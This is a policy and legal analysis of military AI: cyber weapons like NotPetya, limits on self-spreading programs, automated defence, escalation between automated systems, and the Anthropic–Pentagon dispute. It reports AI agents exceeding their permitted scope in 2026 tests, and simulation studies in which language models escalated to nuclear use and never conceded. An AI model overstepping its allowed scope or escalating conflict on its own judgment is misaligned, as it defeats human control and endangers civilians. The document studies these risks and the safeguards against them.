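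There had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, so there is a good argument that IHL applied to NotPetya. On the broad view of what counts as an attack, NotPetya almost certainly violated IHL. Most users of accounting software are civilians, and NotPetya's makers released a program whose spread they could not control. Biggio and Kastelic give a data-wiping program that spreads uncontrollably as an example of an indiscriminate attack.

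On the narrow view, much of the damage might not have counted as an attack. Maersk's chairman said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which suggests that most of the hardware still worked. That reading of the law is difficult to defend, since it may exempt the most destructive cyber operation of its time from the main rules on attack because victims could reinstall their software.

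NotPetya followed fixed instructions and spread out of control without AI. AI could make such a program more dangerous by helping it find new routes when defenders block one. AI could also help a program recognise that it has left the intended network, but only if its makers want it to stop there.

### Limits to set before release

Suppose a program disables one system every two seconds, and an operator needs five minutes to notice a problem, understand it and send an order to stop. The program disables 150 systems in that time. If 2 per cent of them are civilian, that is three civilian systems. To limit the total to ten systems, civilian or not, the operator would have to do all of this in 20 seconds.

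A program that copies itself is much worse. If each copy reached one new system every two seconds, the number of infected systems would double each time, from one to 1,024 in 20 seconds. After that, the size of the network would be almost the only limit. In either case, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack can't depend on the operator alone, so people have to set limits in advance.

The most important limit is a verified list of permitted systems. If the list contains 12 air-defence computers and the program can act on nothing else, it will disable at most 12 systems, however long the operator takes to intervene. The remaining risk is that one of the 12 is no longer a lawful target or that disabling it affects civilians elsewhere. If the force can only describe a type of system, not list individual ones, it should test how often the program misidentifies civilian systems and cap the number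 it may disable.

Because lists go out of date, the program also needs an expiry time. If 1 per cent of the listed computers changed to civilian use each day, about 7 per cent would have changed after a week and 26 per cent after 30 days. Stuxnet's makers gave it an end date and programmed it to cause damage only where it found the equipment they were after. These limits reduced the harm, but the program still spread beyond the plant and infected many other computers.

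People should also restrict what the program may do to each permitted system. If temporarily blocking the battery's launch commands is enough, erasing the whole computer would be hard to justify. Reversible effects let the attacker correct some mistakes. If a listed computer turns out to control a hospital's generator, the attacker can restore the computer if they still have access to it. But a patient could die before the power is restored, so a reversible operation still needs an assessment of civilian harm.

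Finally, the program should stop automatically. An order to stop may never reach a copy on an isolated network, so requiring fresh permission to continue is safer. The program could pause after a set number of systems or when it finds something unexpected. Pausing for five minutes after every ten systems would add 70 minutes to an operation against 150. A force that has spent 15 hours finding a flaw may be able to accept that delay, unless it gives the enemy time to repair the flaw.

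Written instructions to an AI agent are not enough to enforce these limits. In tests in 2026, AI agents exceeded their permitted scope. A force should therefore put the list, the expiry time and the cap in separate controls that the agent can't change, and test those controls as carefully as the agent itself.

Participants in a workshop described by the Lieber Institute noted that fewer precautions are feasible when an operation moves quickly, so it may sometimes be reasonable to rely on an AI's output without checking it. That argument is much weaker for a planned attack, because a force preparing to disable an air-defence battery can verify the target list and set the program's limits days before releasing it, however fast the program then runs.

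## Whether the need for speed justifies removing human decisions

A force that plans an attack can set limits before it releases its software, but a force under attack may have only seconds to respond. Some military leaders and commentators conclude that people cannot keep approving each decision. They argue that the enemy's missiles, drones and cyber tools act at machine speed, so a side that waits for human approval will respond too late and lose. Losing also leads to deaths, including those of civilians the side's soldiers are defending. Unlike Arkin's case for autonomous weapons, this argument could hold even if machines made more mistakes than people.

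### Testing the argument

General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in September 2026 that the advantage in future wars would go to the side that can see and understand first, "decide first, and act first", according to MeriTalk's *Caine Urges Joint Force to Adapt Now for Contested, Technology-Driven War*. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the US Air Force's cyber forces, said in August that AI agents now do in minutes and seconds what once took attackers months or years. "We must field defenses that move just as fast," ExecutiveGov quoted him as saying. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* goes further, arguing that as long as a human handles the "decide" step, the whole cycle runs at human speed.

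The premise about the enemy's speed is true of missiles and increasingly of cyber attacks, but not of fixed targets such as barracks. It is harder to check what the enemy allows its software to do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said of China's conduct in cyber warfare that "the adversary has no rules", according to GovCIO's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that Chinese software attacks without human approval.

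Waiting for approval is more likely to lose the fight when the approval takes up a large share of the total time. Suppose a force needs three hours to find a target, ten minutes to decide and thirty minutes to fly there. Removing the decision would save less than 5 per cent of the time. But if software detects an intrusion in one second and can block it in another, a ten-minute decision takes up almost all of the time, and the damage may be complete before anyone has decided.

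People can certainly die because their side loses a war, but an invader can use that argument as well as the country it invades. If both remove human approval, neither gains an advantage in speed, and both suffer from the machines' mistakes. A government may still fear being the only one that waits for human approval, since it can't inspect the other side's software. That fear is a reason for agreements such as those the United States and China have begun to discuss.

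### Automatic ship defence as a precedent

Navies have accepted automatic fire for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile without an order for each shot. A missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away reaches the ship in about 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, and in about 28 seconds at 900. In 1987 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Stark was not in automatic mode and did not fire at two Iraqi missiles, which hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

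Several conditions make this acceptable, and attacks on land or in networks usually lack most of them.

| Condition | Ship defence | Software that selects targets on land | Software that hacks enemy networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Incoming weapons | People, vehicles and buildings | Computers, including shared ones |
| Area | A few kilometres around the ship | Possibly a whole city or province | Wherever the network leads |
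| Time switched on | While the crew expects an attack | Possibly weeks | Until it expires or someone stops it |
| Civilians at risk | Usually few | Often many | Often many, and hard to see |
| Who sets the pace | The enemy | Usually the attacker | Usually the attacker |

Mistakes happen even under good conditions. In 1991 a Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at decoy material released by the battleship USS Missouri and hit the Missouri. In 2003 American Patriot batteries mistook a British jet and an American jet for missiles and shot them down, killing both crews. The case for automatic fire is much weaker when other aircraft are in the area.

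Defence against a swarm of drones resembles the naval case, at least away from towns. In *'It's not science fiction'*, Barrett (2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, an executive at the counter-drone company Epirus, expects people to begin inside the decision loop and end up outside it. His company would benefit from this change, but he is right that crews may have only seconds to respond.

Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, is a harder case. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, said that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme and say there would be no time for a human to decide on each shot. Like a Phalanx, the shield would shoot at weapons, but it would cover an enormous area. La Nación's *General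 Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that its orbiting interceptors are meant to hit missiles even while they are climbing. If the software mistook a satellite launch for an attack, it could destroy another country's rocket over that country's own territory.

The nearest cyber equivalent to ship defence is software that blocks hostile traffic on a force's own network. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, describes a Pentagon tool that inspects three million packets of data a second. Nobody could approve each one. Wrongly blocking a packet rarely hurts anyone, but breaking into the computer that sent it carries different risks.

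### Speed that is needed and speed that is useful

One way to tell whether speed is needed is to ask what a force would lose if a decision took ten minutes longer. It might lose a ship to an incoming missile, or a town to a launcher that is about to fire. But if the target is a warehouse that has stood in the same place for years, the force would usually lose only a few of that day's strikes.

The opening of the 2026 war with Iran involved both kinds of speed. The Cove's *90 Second War*, an article on an Australian Army website, reports about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, an average of one every 48 seconds. The attackers chose when to start. American planners had reason to hurry because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond, but this applied mainly to targets that could shoot back or escape. If, for example, 300 of the 900 targets were of this kind,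 the attackers could have struck them first and spent another day checking the other 600.

The need for speed affects which precautions are legally "feasible". Britain and several other states take the word to mean "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. An attacker's timetable is one of those circumstances, but it should excuse a missed check only if acting more slowly would have meant losing a real military advantage. Otherwise, any force could avoid its duty to verify targets by setting itself a deadline.

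Forces can also become much faster without removing human decisions. Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, recalled that intercepted intelligence in Iraq once took 16 hours to reach the people who needed it to locate targets. Redesigning the process cut this to about one minute, according to MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026). With a ten-minute check added, the process would still have been almost 90 times as fast as before. Alexander also said that trained people are the best at detecting bad data.

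Where there really is no time, people have to decide earlier. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) agrees with Davidovic that final approval comes too late, but adds that requiring approval at every step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. A ship's captain avoids this dilemma by deciding beforehand what the gun may shoot at and when to switch it on. That works because the captain can predict fairly well what will fly at the ship. A commander who sends software into an unfamiliar city or network has much less basis for such a decision.

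### How two automated systems could escalate

Suppose two states each protect their networks with a program that responds to an intrusion by disabling 50 per cent more computers than the state has lost. A criminal gang disables ten computers in the first state, whose program wrongly attributes the attack to the second state and disables 15 computers there. The second state's program disables about 22 in return, and the exchange continues. If each response takes two seconds, the twentieth comes after 40 seconds and disables more than 33,000 computers. Each government approved a rule that may have seemed a moderate deterrent, but neither decided to start this fight.

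If the second state's program had disabled only half as many computers as it lost, each full round would have been a quarter smaller than the last (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75), and the exchange would have died out. The outcome depends on both states' rules, and states keep such rules secret, so the first state could test its own program thoroughly and still not know whether an exchange would escalate.

Something similar happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss. In the regulators' account, one firm's program began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion at a rate based on trading volume but not on price. Fast trading programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. An automatic safeguard then paused trading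 in those contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

The analogy with automated trading makes war look safer than it is in one respect. The exchange could pause trading for everyone, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, but nobody can pause both sides in a war or undo deaths. A state that pauses alone may give its enemy an opening. But the analogy may exaggerate how easily a war could start this way. Trading programs interact in one market all day, while a military program usually has to find a way into each new system before it can do any damage.

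Wilson and Donnelly, in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, propose automatic "circuit breakers" against such "flash wars", but they accept that AI systems cannot currently wage fully autonomous cyber war against each other. Some of the parts may exist, since Deeks cites reports that the National Security Agency developed, or at least sought, a system that would launch counterattacks by itself. Deeks also worries that such tools could bring states to the brink of war without notice, leaving legislatures no chance to decide whether to fight.

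### Self-defence and automatic counter-hacking

A state that hacks back may claim self-defence, which the UN Charter allows against an "armed attack" despite its ban on force. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, explains that most states reserve this term for the most serious uses of force, while the United States applies it to any. Britain, for example, would count a cyber operation that disabled air traffic control and brought down an airliner as an armed attack.

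The response must then be necessary, meaning that the state cannot stop the attack without force, and proportionate, meaning that it uses no more force than it needs to stop the attack. If hostile software has opened the gates of a dam and the operators can close them by deleting the software, a forcible response is unnecessary. If the only way to stop the flood is to destroy the enemy server that controls the software, destroying it may be necessary, but shutting down the enemy's national power grid as well would be disproportionate. This requirement of proportionality is separate from the proportionality rule in IHL.

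The Australian paper applies these tests to an imaginary program called Chaos, which traces attacks on a state's networks and disables the computers behind them. Before using force, Chaos would have to identify the state responsible, judge whether its operation amounted to an armed attack, and then decide whether force was necessary and how much to use. The paper argues that some of these judgements depend on politics and strategy and can't be coded in advance.

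Uncertainty about the attacker's identity makes this worse. Attackers often work through computers they have hijacked, so Chaos might trace an attack to a hospital's server in a third country. If disabling the server killed patients, the state using Chaos would probably have used force unlawfully against a country that had not attacked it. Good intentions would be no defence, because the ban on force does not depend on intent. Even if Chaos identified the attacker correctly 90 per cent of the time, it would have a 65 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in ten independent responses.

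Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, worries that reading proportionality too strictly would reward whoever strikes first. Margulies would give the victim some leeway if it had taken feasible precautions, such as mapping the adversary's networks beforehand, having a second system monitor the first, and helping to repair unintended damage. This is a sensible approach to deciding how much force to use, but it helps less in deciding whom to use it against, because a map of an adversary's network will not show who hijacked a hospital's server an hour ago.

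Blocking the traffic avoids the problem, because a state can cut off the hospital's server without knowing who controls it. If that stops the attack, force is unnecessary and people have time to investigate. Speed is therefore a good reason to automate blocking but rarely one to automate hacking back. The hardest case is an attack that blocking cannot stop and that will kill people within minutes. A state might prepare a response to that in advance, limited to systems it has already identified.

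### Language models in simulated crises

Several experiments have tested how language models behave when a crisis escalates. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three models as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose their actions without seeing the other's choice, from options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes randomly replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected player knew it was an accident.

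Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it played against itself. The table shows how many of those sides reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2, both through accidents |

No model chose any of the eight options to concede or surrender. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use on one of the six sides it played without a deadline and on all eight it played with one. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the scenarios' effect. Still, a military that tested a model only without time pressure could badly misjudge how it would behave in a crisis.

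*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with separate questions instead of games. It gave them 151 scenarios in many variations, with real countries as the decision-makers, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers. The combined share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

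Part of the gap between the two studies comes from comparing a rate per turn with a rate per game. A 2 per cent chance of nuclear use each turn would add up to about 28 per cent over a 16-turn game, roughly the average length in Payne's tournament. That is still far below Payne's results, so differences in opponents, deadlines or roles probably contributed too.

Neither study shows how likely a deployed system is to start a nuclear war. The models chose from fixed menus, and newer models have since surpassed them. A military system would also have its own instructions, data and tools, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. The results are more relevant to staff who ask a model for options during a crisis, because an officer in a hurry might ask only once and not see how much the answers vary. In Jensen and colleagues' test, all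 five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

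## Limits set by treaties, governments and companies

Verified target lists, expiry times and independent checks protect civilians only if someone makes armed forces use them. Treaties, governments and software suppliers set some limits, but most of these limits concern weapons that strike by themselves. They often leave out software that recommends targets to an officer or breaks into an enemy's network.

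### Legal reviews of new weapons

The Article 36 duty to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare is the broadest of these limits. A reviewer checks whether a weapon, in its expected use, would break the bans on particular weapons or the general rules on attack. For a drone that recognises tanks, a careful reviewer would ask how often it mistakes a bus for a tank and in what terrain, and might approve it only for open country.

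The duty to review weapons binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States is not a party but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974. Enforcement is weak because each state reviews its own weapons, no international body checks the reviews, and the Protocol does not require states to publish the results.

If a supplier delivers a new AI model every three months and a legal review takes six months, a force has to use either an unreviewed model or an old one. But each delivery is an obvious time to start a review. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude does not change once the US military has installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test the security and performance of each replacement before approving it. The order does not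 describe any tests of legality.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, may not cover decision-support software or peacetime data poisoning. The reviews also assess a weapon in general rather than each attack. Reviewers of Maven therefore could not have found the outdated record behind the Minab strike, though they might have asked how the system handles old records.

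### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the phrase does not require a human in the loop or manual control of the weapon. A person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then choose and strike targets by itself. The word "appropriate" lets the same policy cover a ship's gun that must fire within seconds and a drone that searches for hours. But it sets no limit on time or area, so a commander who sends a weapon over an empty valley for half an hour and one who sends it over a province for a month could both claim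 to have met the standard.

Breaking Defense (2023) reports that a new US autonomous weapon needs one senior review before formal development and another before troops receive it, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive either when the military need is urgent. The Department of Defense also requires the weapon to have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* expressly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". An autonomous missile that destroys an air-defence computer would therefore need the directive's two reviews, but a program that erases the same computer's software would not. The directive does cover "non-kinetic" force by autonomous weapons, so a drone that finds and jams radars by itself would probably need the reviews too. Other Pentagon rules, some of them secret,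 may govern cyber tools.

According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the directive also does not cover mines, unarmed platforms and systems that the Pentagon does not consider weapon systems. A program that only recommends targets would usually fall into that last group. The directive binds only the Pentagon, and Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

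A future secretary of defense could rewrite the directive, and a revision was already due in 2026. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline passed in September, and the exclusions in the 2023 text may not last. In July, Tan argued for updating the directive's definitions without overhauling them.

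The separate US doctrine on choosing targets suggests where policy is heading. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine does not necessarily contradict this, since its new chapter is about the future.

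### What Congress requires

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for information. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon has 30 days to tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain it. The 2025 act requires a yearly report through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. Under the act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, the Pentagon must notify Congress when it waives the directive's reviews. The act also orders a common framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses.

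These duties bind the secretary of defense, and Congress can enforce them by withholding money. They make it harder to waive a review quietly but do not forbid any weapon. A yearly report may also reach Congress long after a war has started.

In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced a bill called the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The first ban would be stricter than the directive, which treats a person's decision to activate the weapon as sufficient. But an officer who approved a recommended target after 20 seconds would still have authorised the strike, so the bill would leave most of the problems with human review unsolved. It also would not cover a program that disables computers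 without killing anyone.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since the mid-2010s under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Decisions need consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. An expert group's mandate for 2024 to 2026, as quoted by the United Nations (2025), was to formulate elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

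The treaty's parties then held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with large numbers of drones, was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

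UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in a compromise that, for now, restricts no weapons. Over the next two years, government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement concluded by the end of 2026.

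Opponents of a treaty generally argue that existing IHL is enough, since it already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. They also fear that an early ban would block weapons that might prove more accurate than soldiers. Supporters reply that existing law does not define how much control a person must keep. The US directive supports their point, because the government accepts the need for human judgement but has not defined how much is required.

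Requiring consensus also lets a state get its way by delaying talks. Diplomats said Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and some observers and former military officials think states should prepare to negotiate elsewhere. This would have broad support. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, though they may not all want it to be binding.

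The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is the obvious precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons. States negotiated it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons after talks there had produced only partial limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the legal trade in such mines almost disappeared. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five European states left the ban because they wanted mines for their own defence. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure to leave if they thought it was making them lose a war.

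### What the ICRC would ban

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that target people directly. The second ban is based partly on moral objections to letting a machine choose whom to kill, and would apply even to a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed restrictions on other autonomous weapons. It would limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and limit the duration, area and scale of their use. It would also bar their use where civilians are present and require that people be able to supervise them and switch them off. A naval gun that shoots at missiles could meet these conditions. A drone that hunts tanks might meet them in an empty valley but would not over a market town. Under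 the proposal, a drone that hunts individual soldiers would be illegal everywhere.

These proposals are not binding, and they would not cover Lavender as Israeli officers described it, because people approved those strikes. A state could comply with both proposed bans while its officers approved thousands of names generated by software each day.

States discussed decision-support software in informal UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026. These exchanges were separate from the talks on autonomous weapons and wider in scope, but they created no obligations. Decision-support software is also hard to regulate by treaty because inspectors cannot tell from outside whether an officer spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on a target.

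### What the United States and China said

China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons in principle but defined it narrowly. In a 2022 paper, it described "unacceptable" weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such weapons, so banning only those would change little.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to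 Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

Without a text, nobody can tell what "involved" requires. It could mean approving each strike, or only switching on a weapon that then operates for a week. It is also unclear whether an automated decision to disable a computer counts as a "military decision". By contrast, the White House's written account of a 2024 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi named one decision that people must control, the use of nuclear weapons. An agreement limited to automatic attacks on each other's nuclear command systems, for example, would be just as easy to state but much harder to verify.

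Even so, the statements have some value. They give diplomats a starting point for the dialogue on AI that the two governments announced in September, and either government would suffer politically if it openly handed such decisions to machines.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can refuse military uses that the law allows. Anthropic made the best-known attempt with Claude, which US intelligence and defence agencies began using in 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon permitted foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court order describes these limits as purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor enforce the terms by technical means.

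In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's AI models were not reliable enough to control them.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and set a deadline of 27 February. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare the company a "supply chain risk", or might use a wartime production law to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In March, Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk under two laws.

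The two laws define a supply chain risk differently, which largely explains why two courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court | D.C. appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage or other subversion | Sabotage, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
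| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. Officials had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government later conceded that the company did not have the access to do so. Lin also noted that the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

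The Washington judges relied on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude, before delivery, to refuse some tasks. The majority held that this "manipulates" the product whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. They found no retaliation because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without trouble and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term, according to the opinion as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate as a supply chain risk any contractor that enforces lawful terms the government dislikes. The National Law Review adds that the majority's reading could even cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

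The Pentagon's ban therefore remains in force, and contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department. The ban does not exclude Anthropic from the whole federal government, as ETV Bharat notes in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, possibly before the full appeals court, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

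US forces used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. On 20 November, Michael said the Pentagon no longer used it for "war activities", in an interview quoted by Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His account of the terms is much broader than the two refusals in the court record. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), which is sympathetic to the government, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted.

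### Whether suppliers should set limits

The best argument for suppliers' limits is that a developer may know better than its customer how a model fails. If a company's tests show that its model confuses ambulances with troop carriers at night, the company has good reason not to let it choose targets at night. The law may not stop the customer from using it that way, and "all lawful uses" could include a fully autonomous weapon, since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike. The law professor Michael Dorf argues in Verdict that such weapons may already violate customary law, but that Anthropic still had sound reasons to want explicit terms instead of relying on customary law.

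Critics object that a private company should not decide how an elected government fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a force faces uncertainty in its operations if it depends on a product whose supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception, which would not help a crew with 28 seconds to stop a missile.

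Fixing the terms before the sale removes much of this uncertainty. A force that knows it is not allowed to put a model in an autonomous drone can buy a different model for the drone. The objection is stronger when the terms are vague, when the supplier can change them during a war, or when no other product is good enough.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, but whether the government may punish a company for refusing is a separate question. If a company that refuses can also lose its business with other military contractors, fewer companies will warn the Pentagon that a product is unsafe for a particular use. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its petition, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026).

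One supplier's limits are weak protection for civilians because the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls the rejection of Anthropic's terms a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. That may be too strong, since the directive still applied, but the dispute shows that a safeguard in a contract lasts only as long as both sides want the contract. Anthropic's terms also allowed most of the practices that worry critics of military AI, including offensive hacking and the use of Claude to help officers find targets.

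### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's published account, the agreement allows use for all lawful purposes but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction adds little to Directive 3000.09 and would weaken if the Pentagon relaxed the directive. OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety software running and involve its own security-cleared staff. The cloud restriction may matter most, because a drone that has lost its connection could not use the model. Amodei, who runs a competing company, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted in the California order.

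After leaving Project Maven in 2018, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons. In February 2025, it replaced that pledge with a general commitment to human oversight and widely accepted principles of international law. In April 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly states that the models are not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

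All three companies mention autonomous weapons in their terms, but only Anthropic insisted on a ban that applied regardless of what the government considered lawful or appropriate. None of these terms is known to restrict software that recommends targets to a person, or lawful hacking of an enemy's military systems.

The table shows how far each limit reaches. The general rules of IHL apply in wartime whether or not a specific limit does.

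| Limit | Decision support | Autonomous weapons | Deceiving or corrupting enemy AI | Autonomous hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 review | Disputed | Yes | Probably, if it is a new method of warfare | Yes, if it is a new weapon, means or method of warfare |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Mostly no | Yes | Mostly no | No, expressly excluded |
| US defence authorisation acts | Assessment of AI models only | Reports and notices only | No specific limit | No specific limit |
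| AI Guardrails Act (proposed) | Not if a person authorises the strike | Yes, if they kill | No | Mostly no |
| UN instrument (in preparation) | Unlikely | Yes, if states agree | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| ICRC treaty proposal | No | Yes | No | Not specifically |
| US and Chinese statements | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's two refusals | No | Yes, if lethal | No | No |
| OpenAI's terms | No known limit | Only where law or policy requires human control | No known limit | No known limit |
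| Google's reported terms | No known limit | Statement of intent, no veto | No known limit | No known limit |
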